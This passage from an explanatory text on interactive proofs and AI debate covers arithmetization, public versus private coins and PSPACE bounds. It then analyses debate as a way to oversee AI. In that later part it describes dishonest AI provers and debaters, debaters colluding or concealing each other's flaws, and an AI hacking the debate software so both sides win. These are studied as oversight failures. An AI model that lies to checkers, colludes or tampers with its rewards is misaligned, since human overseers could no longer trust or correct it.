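then draws a new random number $r'$ to replace $r$. The claim is now that the unreduced polynomial has the value $p(r')$ at $r'$.

Suppose the cheat from the earlier example uses this version of the protocol. Its opening polynomial is again $x$, but the true polynomial is now the constant 0. The verifier draws 5, so the cheat must defend the value 5. In the reduction round, it sends $x$ again instead of $x-x^2$, and this passes the check because $(1-5)\cdot 0+5\cdot 1=5$. The verifier then draws 8, so the cheat must defend the value 8, but the true value is $8-64=-56$, which is 45 modulo 101. The cheat's claim is still false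 after the reduction, so the verifier can continue to test it at the next operation.

Alexander Shen introduced this form of degree reduction to simplify Shamir's proof. His three-page paper appeared right after Shamir's in the same journal issue.

### How many rounds and how much error?

The full protocol reduces every remaining variable after each quantifier. If $R_i$ stands for degree reduction in $x_i$, the prover makes claims about the expression

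$$\exists x_1\,R_1\;\forall x_2\,R_1R_2\;\exists x_3\,R_1R_2R_3\;\cdots\;P(x_1,\ldots,x_n).$$

The operations apply from right to left. The innermost reductions bring the degree of $P$ down to 1 in every variable. The next quantifier raises each degree to at most 2, further reductions bring it back to 1, and so on. The prover and verifier remove the operations from left to right, one per round. There are $n$ quantifiers and $1+2+\cdots+n$ reductions, for a total of $n(n+3)/2$ rounds. The formula about $x$ and $y$ takes five rounds, and a formula with 100 variables takes 5,150.

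In every round, if the current claim is false, the true polynomial fails the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a false one. The false polynomial agrees with the true one on at most $d$ numbers, and unless the verifier draws one of them, the next claim is also false. The verifier's random draw plays the role that Bob played in debate, where he kept a false formula false by choosing the right bits. If the claim is still false at the last step, the verifier finds this out by evaluating $P$ itself.

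Katz adds up the chances of escape:

| Rounds | Number | Chance of escape in each |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | $n$ | $1/q$ |
| Innermost reductions | $n$ | $3m/q$ |
| Other reductions | $n(n-1)/2$ | $2/q$ |

The total is at most

$$\frac{3mn+n^2}{q}.$$

With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the numerator is 130,000. If $q$ is a prime just above $10^{18}$, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding. Each extra digit in $q$ makes the error about ten times smaller and adds little work. All but the last 100 of the prover's polynomials have at most three coefficients. Beame and Lowd use a much smaller prime, on the order of $mn^3$ (400 million here), which is enough if an error of $1/n$ is acceptable.

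The prover can use the same protocol to show that a formula is false, by claiming the value 0 at the start instead of 1.

The number of rounds grows with the formula, and theorists don't expect anyone to find a way around this. Lund and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of rounds were enough for everything in IP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that all its levels above some point would be the same class. Each level corresponds to debates with a fixed number of statements. Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse. The number of rounds can still be reduced in some protocols. For example, Babai found a way to merge all the smaller tables in the permanent protocol at once, which cuts the number of rounds from about $n^2$ to about $n$.

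### Shamir's original version

Shamir kept the degrees low by changing the formula before turning it into a polynomial. As Babai describes it, he used products for "for all" and ordinary sums for "there is", so only the "for all" quantifiers doubled the degree. After each "for all", he inserted new variables that were copies of all the earlier ones and used the copies from then on. No variable then passed through more than two "for all" quantifiers, so its degree could double only twice. These changes can lengthen the formula to roughly the square of its original length.

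Using sums also means that the value of a true formula can be any positive number. For a formula of length $n$, repeated multiplication can make the value as large as $2^{2^n}$, which has exponentially many digits. Shamir's prover therefore begins by giving a prime below $2^n$ that doesn't divide the value, along with a proof that it is prime. For a true formula, such a prime always exists once $n$ is above 5, because the product of all the primes below $2^n$ exceeds $2^{2^n}$, so they can't all divide the value. For a false formula, the value is 0, which every prime divides. With Shen's rules, the value is always 0 or 1, so the verifier can choose the prime itself.

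In both versions, the verifier sends only random numbers, which it draws publicly. Babai notes that Shamir's protocol thus gave a new and direct proof that public coins are as powerful as private ones.

### Why one prover cannot go beyond PSPACE

Even an unlimited prover can't help a polynomial-time verifier decide problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work backwards through all possible conversations, just as it can with a debate. In a debate, the machine takes the minimum at Bob's turns, because Bob picks the worst branch for Alice. The calculation for a single prover differs only at the verifier's turns, where Katz takes the average over the possible messages, weighted by their probability, because the verifier picks its branch by chance.

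The result is the highest probability with which any prover can get the verifier to accept the claim. Under the usual definition of IP, the claim is true if this probability is above 2/3 and false if it is below 1/3.

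## Who challenges the claim, and why does only one model need randomness?

In an interactive proof the verifier challenges the claim, and in a debate the opponent, Bob, does. The verifier needs randomness because a prover that could predict the challenges could prepare false answers to fit them. Bob doesn't need randomness because he picks whichever reply hurts Alice most, and she can't escape that reply even if she predicts it.

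### What the judge and the verifier do

In a debate, the judge never has to decide where to look for a mistake. If a quantified formula has 100 variables, the judge does nothing until Alice and Bob have chosen all 100 bits, and then makes a single check.

In an interactive proof about the same formula, the verifier checks a polynomial and draws a random number in each of the 5,150 rounds, then evaluates the formula's polynomial itself.

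Neither the judge nor the verifier knows where the lie is. In a debate, Bob knows and leads the judge to it. The verifier in an interactive proof has no such helper, so it tests the claim at random points, where a lie would almost certainly show. The judge's job is also simpler, because it only has to apply $\varphi$ to bits, or the machine's rules to one step, whereas the verifier has to evaluate $\varphi$ as a polynomial at numbers that don't stand for true or false.

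### Why a verifier without coins reaches only NP

If the verifier tosses no coins, each of its questions depends only on the claim and the prover's earlier answers. The prover can therefore run the verifier's algorithm itself and work out the whole exchange before it begins. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, use this to prove that such a verifier can settle only problems in NP.

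Write $V$ for the verifier's algorithm, $x$ for the claim and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ for the prover's answers. The questions are

$$v_1 = V(x), \qquad v_2 = V(x,a_1), \qquad v_3 = V(x,a_1,a_2), \qquad \ldots$$

The certificate is the written exchange $v_1, a_1, v_2, a_2, \ldots$. A checker recomputes each question from the answers before it, and confirms that it matches the written one and that $V$ accepts at the end. This takes polynomial time because there are polynomially many questions and $V$ computes each in polynomial time.

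- If the claim is true, some prover convinces the verifier, and the record of their exchange passes the check.
- If the claim is false, no record passes. If one did, a prover could simply recite its answers. The verifier would ask exactly the questions in the record and accept, but soundness rules this out.

Every problem that a verifier without randomness can settle is therefore in NP. Such a verifier can also settle every problem in NP, since the prover can just send the certificate. A longer conversation doesn't let it settle any more problems than a single message does.

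The false formula "there is an $x$ different from every $y$" shows what goes wrong when the prover knows the verifier's draw in advance. The true opening polynomial is $x-x^2$, which is 81 at $x=5$ when the verifier works modulo 101. A prover that knew the verifier would draw 5 could open with $20x-19$ instead. This passes the verifier's check for a "there is" quantifier because it equals 1 at $x=1$. It also equals 81 at $x=5$, so the remaining claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on and be certain of acceptance. If the prover can't predict the verifier's draws, it has at most a 4% chance of getting this formula accepted.

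Arora and Barak note that interactive proofs also reduce to NP if the verifier must never accept a false claim, even when it can toss coins. If a claim is true, at least one sequence of coin tosses leads to acceptance, so the prover can write down that sequence and the exchange as a proof, and no such record exists for a false claim. To go beyond NP, a verifier must therefore risk accepting a false claim. It doesn't have to risk rejecting a true one, because requiring that an honest prover always succeeds does not shrink the class IP.

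Single-prover interactive proofs need randomness to reach PSPACE only if NP and PSPACE differ, as most theorists expect. Theorists don't expect randomness to add much power to ordinary computation. Interaction and randomness each seem weak alone, and Arora and Barak find it surprising that together they reach PSPACE.

### Why debate escapes this limit

The judge in a debate tosses no coins either, yet debate reaches PSPACE. Suppose Alice replaced the debate about the same false formula with a written record in which she chose $x=0$, Bob chose $y=1$, and she won. Every move in this record is legal, but the real Bob would have chosen $y=0$.

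A checker can recompute the questions of a verifier that uses no randomness by running the verifier's algorithm. But finding Bob's best moves can be as hard as solving the original problem, so Bob himself has to make them.

Bob can be predictable because he sees what Alice has said before he answers, so he can always choose the reply that refutes it. Alice may know for certain that Bob will copy her bit, but she still has to choose one, and she loses with either. Bob only needs to choose second. If he had to choose $y$ first, Alice could pick the opposite bit and win with a false claim. An interactive proof needs the same order, so the prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next number. The number must also be unpredictable, because the verifier doesn't choose it in response to the lie. Any particular number exposes most false polynomials but misses a few, and a prover that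 knew the number in advance would send one of those few.

Randomness can still reduce how much the judge has to read. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes debates in which the judge reads only a constant number of bits, however long the debate is. The debaters write their moves in a special code, and the judge tosses coins to decide which bits to read. The number of tosses grows with the logarithm of the question's length. These debates also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, but the judge has some chance of naming the wrong winner.

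### Private and public coins

A random challenge must stay unpredictable only until the prover commits to the answer being tested. In the protocol for quantified formulas, the verifier can announce each random number as soon as it is chosen, because the prover can no longer change its polynomial. Arora and Barak explain the names Arthur and Merlin by saying that Merlin cannot predict Arthur's future coin tosses, but Arthur cannot hide past ones from him.

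In other protocols, such as the test for squares, the verifier must keep its coin toss secret because the prover answers after the toss. A similar test works when the prover claims that no renaming of the towns turns one map of towns and roads into another. Nobody knows a short certificate for such a claim in general.

1. The verifier secretly picks one of the maps at random.
2. It shuffles the names of the towns and sends the result to the prover.
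3. The prover has to say which map the verifier started from.

If the maps are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same map under different names, it can only guess.

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins replaces this guessing game with a claim about how many maps the verifier could have sent. Suppose there are six towns and neither map has any symmetry, so that every renaming gives a different result. Each map then has $6! = 720$ renamed versions. If the maps are different, the verifier could have sent any of 1,440 maps. If they are the same, it could have sent only 720, because both maps have the same renamed versions. The prover now has to show that the number is 1,440.

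1. The verifier picks a random function that sorts all possible maps into 4,096 boxes. It also picks one box at random, and shows the prover both choices.
2. The prover has to produce a map from the list that lies in the chosen box, together with the renaming that puts it on the list.

With 720 maps, at most 720 boxes contain anything, so the prover succeeds at most 18% of the time. With 1,440 maps, it succeeds at least 26% of the time, by a bound that Arora and Barak derive. The verifier repeats the test many times and accepts if the prover succeeds in more than about 21% of the attempts. The verifier doesn't need to hide anything from the prover, because a prover with too few maps can't fill the empty boxes however much it knows.

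The general conversion works the same way. The prover argues that a large share of the original verifier's possible coin sequences would have led that verifier to accept. The conversion adds at most two rounds, however long the original protocol is. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) conclude in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* that a verifier can rely on random questions that hide nothing instead of clever questions that hide secrets.

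The conversion weakens the test. In each round, the prover groups the verifier's possible next messages by how many accepting coin sequences lead to each one, and reports the size of every group. Goldwasser and Sipser's verifier tests only the group with the most such sequences, so the prover can exaggerate the sizes of the others without risk. In every round, this can shrink the advantage of true claims over false ones by a factor proportional to the number of coins. Goldreich and Leshkowitz's verifier instead chooses the group at random, with larger groups more likely, which reduces the loss to a constant factor per round.

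According to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, Goldwasser and Sipser's public-coin method also increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This doesn't matter for a prover with unlimited computing power, but it would for a real machine.

### Minimums and averages

Side by side, the values of a debate and of an interactive proof with public coins differ only in that averages over the verifier's random draws $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ replace Bob's minimums:

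$$\text{debate:}\quad \max_{x_1}\,\min_{x_2}\,\max_{x_3}\cdots H \qquad\qquad \text{proof:}\quad \max_{a_1}\,\operatorname{avg}_{r_1}\,\max_{a_2}\,\operatorname{avg}_{r_2}\cdots V.$$

Here $H$ and $V$ are 1 if the judge picks Alice or the verifier accepts, and 0 otherwise.

A machine with polynomial memory can compute both values branch by branch. Private coins complicate the second calculation, because the prover has to choose its answers without knowing the tosses, but we can handle this by counting coin sequences. Suppose the verifier tosses $\ell$ coins in all. For a partial conversation $c$, let $N(c)$ be the number of coin sequences that are consistent with $c$ and lead the verifier to accept if the prover plays optimally from there.

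- For a finished conversation, the machine goes through all $2^\ell$ coin sequences and counts those that would have produced exactly these questions and led to acceptance.
- When the verifier is about to speak, $N(c)$ is the sum of the counts for its possible next questions, because each coin sequence leads to exactly one of them.
- When the prover is about to speak, $N(c)$ is the largest count among its possible answers.

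The best prover's chance of success is the count at the start divided by $2^\ell$. In the guessing game with maps, if the claim is true, the prover can succeed on every coin sequence. If the two maps are the same, each question could have come from equally many coin sequences for either choice of map, so any answer is wrong for half of those sequences.

No count exceeds $2^\ell$, so each takes at most $\ell+1$ bits, and the machine stores only a few counts for each of polynomially many levels. This proves that IP lies within PSPACE, even with private coins. The best possible prover also needs only polynomial memory, because it can choose its answers by the same calculation.

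The choice between minimum and average matters when the number of messages is fixed. Most theorists expect that each extra statement lets a debate settle more problems. Arora and Barak report, however, that interactive proofs with public coins and the usual gap between true and false claims settle the same class of problems with any fixed number of messages from two upwards. With two messages, the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies once.

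### Games against nature

In *Games against nature* (1985), Papadimitriou studied games against an opponent who moves at random. In this version of the quantifier game, Alice still sets the "there is" bits, but coin tosses set the "for all" bits. As Feigenbaum describes the model, Alice's chance of winning must be at least 1/2 if her claim is true and below 1/2 if it is false. Papadimitriou proved that these games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

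It isn't hard to see how a player who tosses coins can replace Bob. If the formula is true, Alice has a strategy that beats every possible Bob, so she wins with probability 1. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply at each of his turns. Suppose he sets $k$ bits. The coins make all $k$ of the winning choices with probability at least $1/2^k$, so Alice wins with probability at most

$$1-\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

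Her chance of winning is therefore 1 for a true formula and less than 1 for a false one. To move the threshold to 1/2, we can add a final coin toss and make Alice lose if it comes up tails. This halves both chances, so a true formula gives exactly 1/2 and a false one gives less.

Averages alone are thus enough to reach PSPACE in theory, but the verifier couldn't use this result. With 100 variables, half of them Bob's, Alice might lose only one game in $2^{50}$ when her claim is false, so the verifier would have to watch about $10^{15}$ games to expect a single loss.

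Arthur–Merlin games require a proper gap:

| Game | Who plays against Alice | Her chance if the claim is true | Her chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A perfect opponent | 1 | 0 |
| Game against nature | Coin tosses | At least 1/2 | Below 1/2 |
| Arthur–Merlin game | Coin tosses | At least 2/3 | At most 1/3 |

With a gap between 1/3 and 2/3, a verifier that runs the protocol 101 times and goes with the majority errs less than once in a thousand cases. Feigenbaum calls this gap requirement "seemingly very stringent", but the class of problems is still PSPACE. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues write in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that "random quantification with bounded error" can replace "for all".

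Arithmetization creates this gap. When coins set the bits, a false formula can survive all but one in $10^{15}$ games. The same formula has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving the polynomial protocol, if the prime is large enough. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes the technique as turning ordinary games into ones where Merlin has an exponentially small chance of winning from any losing position.

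The improved game can itself be written as a formula whose variables Alice and the coins set in turn. Feigenbaum states the theorem that, for every problem in PSPACE and every $\varepsilon<1$, a polynomial-time translation produces such a formula with $n$ variables. Alice wins the game on this formula with certainty if the answer is "yes", and with probability below $2^{-n^{\varepsilon}}$ if it is "no". With $\varepsilon=1/2$ and 10,000 variables, her chance of winning in the "no" case is below $2^{-100}$. Random bits can therefore replace Bob, provided that the formula is built so that most random choices hurt a false claim.

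### One wrong step in a million

Suppose a machine produces a calculation with a million steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and a checker can test any individual step. If the checker tests 100 different steps at random, it has a 0.01% chance of finding the error. To have a 50% chance, it would have to test half a million steps. The same arithmetic applies to a person who spot-checks a machine's work.

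An able opponent names the wrong step, so the checker needs to test only that one. If the machine has stated only the final result, the halving protocol reaches a wrong step in 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. An opponent that can't find the error is no better than a random check.

A single prover needs an algebraic encoding. Each step has a 20-bit address, and a function $E$ is 1 at the address of the wrong step and 0 at every other address. If the wrong step's address is all ones, $E$ is $x_1x_2\cdots x_{20}$, the same polynomial as for the statement "all 20 bits are 1". For any other address, $1-x_i$ replaces $x_i$ wherever the address has a 0. If the calculation is correct, $E$ is zero everywhere. If it has a wrong step and the verifier draws each $x_i$ at random modulo a prime just above a billion, the chance that $E$ is zero is at most 20 in a billion.

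The verifier asks the prover for the value of $E$ at the random point and tests the answer with sum-check, because working out the value alone would mean redoing the whole check step by step. Sum-check needs a short formula that describes which steps are wrong and that the verifier can evaluate at numbers other than 0 and 1. In a debate, the opponent can name the wrong step without this formula, as long as the judge can recognize the error.

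## What does each model guarantee if the AI is dishonest?

In a single-prover interactive proof, any prover, however dishonest or clever, has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim. Debate protects the judge only if one of the debaters argues for the right answer and is good enough to win. If both debaters lie, or the honest one plays badly, the judge can accept a false claim without noticing anything wrong.

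### The two definitions

Both definitions use a high probability $c$ for completeness and a low probability $s$ for soundness. In a debate, the judge accepts a claim by picking Alice, who argues that it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as an algorithm for the judge and an honest strategy for each debater. The table gives the required chance of acceptance.

| | Interactive proof | Debate |
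|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | At least $c$ with the honest prover | At least $c$ with an honest Alice, whatever Bob does |
| The claim is false | At most $s$, whatever the prover does | At most $s$ with an honest Bob, whatever Alice does |

Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989), in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, remark that the prover seems to be "responsible" for completeness and the verifier for soundness. The prover has to find convincing answers when the claim is true, and the verifier has to ask challenges that expose a false claim. In a debate, Bob takes over responsibility for soundness from the verifier.

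The definition of debate guarantees nothing when both debaters are dishonest. If Alice defends the false formula "there is an $x$ different from every $y$" and Bob fails to copy her bit, the judge accepts the formula, whether Bob made a mistake or agreed to help Alice.

A single prover defending the same formula has at most a 4% chance of success when the verifier works modulo 101. This limit comes from the number of points at which two different polynomials can agree, so it doesn't depend on what the prover knows or wants. The limit also holds for a group of AIs that plan their answers together, because they then act as one prover.

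*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. The protocol for quantified formulas has statistical soundness. Some protocols have only the weaker computational soundness, so a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can compute, and the verifier has to assume some limit on the AI's computing power.

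### What a refusal or a rejection means

An interactive proof can't force the prover to help. If the prover refuses to answer or sends nonsense, the verifier rejects even a true claim. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the claim is false, because the prover may have been unable or unwilling to defend a true one.

A dishonest prover can withhold the answer to a PSPACE problem, but it has only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a wrong one. The verifier can ask the prover to prove a claim and also to prove its opposite, and accept whichever one the prover succeeds in proving. If the prover fails at both, the verifier learns nothing about the answer.

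In a debate, the judge treats silence as a concession. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge assumes he has conceded that it is green.

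Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar proposal for trained debaters. After training, people no longer judge the debates, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw or breaks off the protocol. If Bob misses a flaw or has a reason to hide it, users will therefore trust a false answer. In an interactive proof, a prover's silence leaves the verifier without an answer but never makes it accept a false one.

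Debaters also need a way to say that a question is too hard. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose the question is who can force a win in a long board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice can claim that 100 moves are too few to settle it. She then plays to delay the end, while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim; otherwise, she has justified it.

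Irving and colleagues point out that users would notice if the debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. But users might not notice if Alice failed to admit ignorance when she should have and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out.

### Making the error smaller

The verifier can make its chance of error arbitrarily small by repeating the protocol, as in the test for squares. An honest prover in the protocol for quantified formulas always succeeds, so the verifier can reject after a single failure. If it repeats the protocol ten times modulo 101, a prover defending the false formula about $x$ and $y$ has less than a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance of passing every time. Chen and colleagues note that running the repetitions in parallel keeps the number of rounds the same, while communication and computation grow in proportion to the number of copies.

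Repeating the debate doesn't help the judge if Bob is dishonest or weak. The error isn't due to chance, so ten debates between the same two debaters can all end in the same wrong verdict.

In some interactive proofs, an honest prover with a true claim occasionally fails to convince the verifier by chance. For example, the verifier might toss three public coins, and the honest prover can convince it unless they come up 000. Furer and colleagues showed how to remove this kind of error from any interactive proof.

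1. Before the toss, the prover picks two patterns, 000 and 111.
2. The verifier tosses its three coins once, and the two of them play two copies of the protocol side by side.
3. In each copy, the verifier flips the coins at the positions where that copy's pattern has a 1. The first copy therefore uses the original toss, and the second uses its opposite.
4. The verifier accepts if the prover succeeds in at least one copy.

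If the coins come up 000, the second copy uses 111 and the prover succeeds there, so it now succeeds on every sequence of tosses. If a prover with a false claim could succeed on at most one of the eight sequences in the original protocol, it can succeed on at most two with two copies. Playing both copies at once gives it no further advantage, because a prover could imitate the second copy by itself while playing the original protocol.

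For a protocol with $k$ coins, Furer and colleagues use $k$ patterns and $k$ copies. They first repeat the original protocol until its error $\epsilon$ is below $1/(3k)$. If the prover picks its patterns at random, any given toss fails in all $k$ copies with probability at most $\epsilon^k$. There are $2^k$ possible tosses, so the chance that any of them fails in every copy is at most $(2\epsilon)^k$, which is less than 1. So some set of patterns works for every toss, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find it. A false claim succeeds with probability at most $k\epsilon$, which is less than 1/3, and the verifier can reduce this by further repetition. The conversion adds only one round.

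The verifier can't remove the chance of accepting a false claim in the same way, because interactive proofs without that chance reach only NP. A deterministic debate has $c=1$ and $s=0$, so it makes neither kind of error, and it still reaches PSPACE.

Debate can reach PSPACE without any chance of error only because its soundness assumes that Bob is honest. If no two debaters, honest or not, could ever get the judge to accept a false claim, then the record of any debate that Alice won would prove her claim. A checker could verify that record in polynomial time, so debate would settle only problems in NP.

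The verifier relies on its coins instead. Furer and colleagues warn that error bounds for ideal coins may not hold for pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates by a fixed rule. An honest prover that succeeds on every possible toss still succeeds with pseudorandom coins, but a dishonest prover that can predict the coins may convince the verifier of a false claim. A judge who tosses no coins doesn't have this weakness.

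### Why would a debater be honest?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which must be truthful. They find the last requirement particularly concerning. People want to check AI systems because they don't know whether the systems are honest, so a method that requires an honest AI seems to assume the honesty it is supposed to check.

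Irving and colleagues hope that competition will make honesty the best way to win. They don't assume that either debater is honest by nature. Their argument relies on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that a debater with the right answer can always beat one with a wrong answer, and that each wins half the time if both give the right answer. If Bob gives a wrong answer in 10% of debates, an honest Alice wins all of those and half of the rest, or 55%. Bob could raise his own share from 45% to 50% by always answering correctly. At equilibrium, therefore, both debaters give the right answer.

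The rules don't force anyone to defend a lie, since both debaters may give the same answer. This differs from a school debating contest, where one side may have to argue for a position it knows to be wrong.

The equilibrium argument answers part of the objection by showing that training can produce truthfulness. But it assumes that the right answer wins, which again depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues also point out that debaters have a reason to be truthful only where that claim holds. The claim is a theorem when the debate is about a quantified formula and the judge follows a fixed algorithm, but nobody has proved anything similar for human judges.

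Training also has to bring the debaters close to the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a way in which this could fail:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws.
2. Since neither lies any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

Training each debater against older versions of its opponent can sometimes prevent this cycle, but Irving and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to. They also admit that they have no solid argument about nearly perfect debaters. They hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't try to mislead the judge.

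A single prover also needs training, and it may learn its task badly. The proof then loses completeness, because the prover fails to convince the verifier of some true claims, but its chance of convincing the verifier of a false one stays below the same limit. In a debate, mistakes in training can also weaken the judge's protection against false claims.

### Do the debaters have to be equally able?

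Giving two debaters the same general ability is easy. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which a system trains against a copy of itself, so both debaters use the same neural network. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while preparing a statement. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

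Two equally able debaters can still have unequal tasks. Speaking first may be an advantage or a disadvantage, so Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously or holding a second debate with the order reversed. One side's case may also be harder to explain to the judge, and reversing the order doesn't make it easier.

The definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows the debaters to differ in ability. The honest debater has to win within a limited running time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The researchers describe this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

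The halving protocol shows how a weaker Bob can beat a stronger Alice. Suppose they dispute the result of a computation with a million steps, and Bob can run all of them. When Alice states the configuration at the midpoint, he compares it with his own. If hers is wrong, he disputes the first half, and otherwise he disputes the second. Even if Alice can compute far more than Bob, this doesn't help her, because when her result is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states. If the computation has $2^{100}$ steps, Bob can't run it, so he can't tell which half to dispute.

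When the dispute is about a computation of feasible length, Bob therefore needs enough ability to check that computation, but he doesn't have to match everything Alice can do. This doesn't settle what happens when two AIs argue in ordinary language and the stronger one can find arguments that the weaker one doesn't understand.

### Could the debaters collude?

Debate discourages collusion by making the game zero-sum. Suppose Bob lets Alice win today in return for a win tomorrow. If Alice keeps the deal, each ends up with one win and one loss, which two equal debaters could have expected anyway. Alice also has no reason to keep it. Irving and colleagues note that debaters who remember earlier debates therefore gain nothing by treating them as one long game.

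Well-meant changes to the rewards can undo this. Irving and colleagues point out that trainers can't simply reward both debaters when both are honest, because they have no independent definition of honesty. They could only reward statements that sound honest, and the debaters could then tell lies that agree with each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives two similar cases. If both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, or both lose something when a debate is inconclusive, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes.

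The debaters may also find rewards outside the rules. Irving and colleagues consider an AI that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides always win. Bob could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but he would have to prefer that to winning every future debate. The zero-sum rule prevents collusion only if the debaters can't change how the rewards work and care only about those rewards.

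### When does the truth win?

Kovařík and Carey test the link between winning and telling the truth in a simple model they call feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The question is about a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features.

1. Both debaters see the whole list, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed $N$.
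3. The judge, who knows how likely each possible world was at the start, works out the expected value of the quantity from the revealed features.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the true answer. They assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. So if the truth loses in this model, it must be because of which features the debaters chose to reveal.

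If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, feature debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on $N+1$, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which feature debate can fail.

An honest debater can lose if the answer depends on more features than she may reveal. Suppose each debater may reveal ten features, and the question is whether eleven particular features all equal exactly 1. They do, but the judge knows only that each could have been any number from 0 to 1. Alice correctly answers yes and reveals ten of them. The judge still thinks it practically impossible that the eleventh is also exactly 1, so Bob wins with the wrong answer by revealing irrelevant features.

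**Unstable debates.** Suppose the features are bits and the question is whether an odd number of the eleven are 1. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the last bit is known, so the best answer for both debaters is 1/2, which is certainly wrong. If 1s are rare, the judge always expects the remaining bits to be 0. Each time a debater reveals a 1, the judge confidently switches sides, so the last speaker has the advantage.

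**Distracting evidence.** Suppose a rare fault would make Alice's answer wrong, but an equally rare repair cancels it, so her answer is correct. The judge gives no weight to the fault until Bob reveals it, and then stops believing Alice until she reveals the repair. If the repair has five parts, she needs five turns to answer one of Bob's. A dishonest debater can use such objections to keep an honest one busy until the debate ends.

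Debate favors the truth more when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as questionnaire replies from people who haven't influenced each other. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the debaters reveal. The order of speaking doesn't matter, and each debater's best strategy is to present their strongest arguments. The judge's remaining error depends only on the evidence the debaters had no time to present.

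If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can limit this error. Suppose there are 30 relevant features, each debater has revealed ten, and the last argument on each side changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.1. Then none of the ten remaining features can change the odds by more than that, and together they can change them by a factor of at most $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. If the judge ends up 90% confident, the full evidence would support between 78% and 96% confidence.

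Short debates can also come close to the truth if some features matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a case in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most $L$ in total, and the $i$-th feature accounts for at most $L/2^i$ of this, the error after $N$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about a thousandth of $L$.

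Kovařík and Carey also suggest repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed, a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If optimal debaters can move the judge's estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 by changing who speaks last, the debate can produce an error of at least 0.2, since any true value is at least 0.2 away from one of the two estimates. But a debate can pass this test and still be wrong, as in the unfair question about eleven features, where Bob wins whoever speaks last.

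These failures depend partly on how little the debaters can say. In the debate about primes, Alice made claims about whole ranges of numbers and could not change them later. The same method can determine whether an odd number of eleven bits are 1. Alice says whether each half contains an odd or even number of 1s, Bob picks the half where she is wrong, and after four rounds they disagree about a single bit. In the unfair question, Alice can claim that all eleven features equal 1 and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't.

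Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to debate's success, but their model leaves them out. Its results are therefore better evidence of how debates can go wrong than of how often they will. High-level claims help only if the opponent can find the false part, and a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

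## What changes when correctness depends on human judgement?

When correctness depends on human judgement, debate can still settle every problem in PSPACE, but a single prover no longer can. In the last step of the single-prover protocol, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at random numbers such as 5 and 3, and people have no opinion about a case described by such numbers. A debate ends with an ordinary case that the judge can show to a person.

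### Human judgement as an oracle

Until now, the verifier and the judge have had a written formula $\varphi$ to check at the end, but many tasks don't come with one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts laws and contracts. Whether a passage is right depends on how people would interpret it, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. An expert can read a passage and judge it, but nobody can write that judgement as a formula.

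Theorists model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A machine writes a question as a string of bits and gets a yes-or-no answer in one step. In the model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the oracle can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

The judge is now a procedure that can consult a person. All the parties have access to the same oracle for human judgement, but in practice a person answers only the questions asked by the judge or verifier, so only those take up human time. When a debater or prover asks a question, the AI predicts what the person would say, using what it learned in training.

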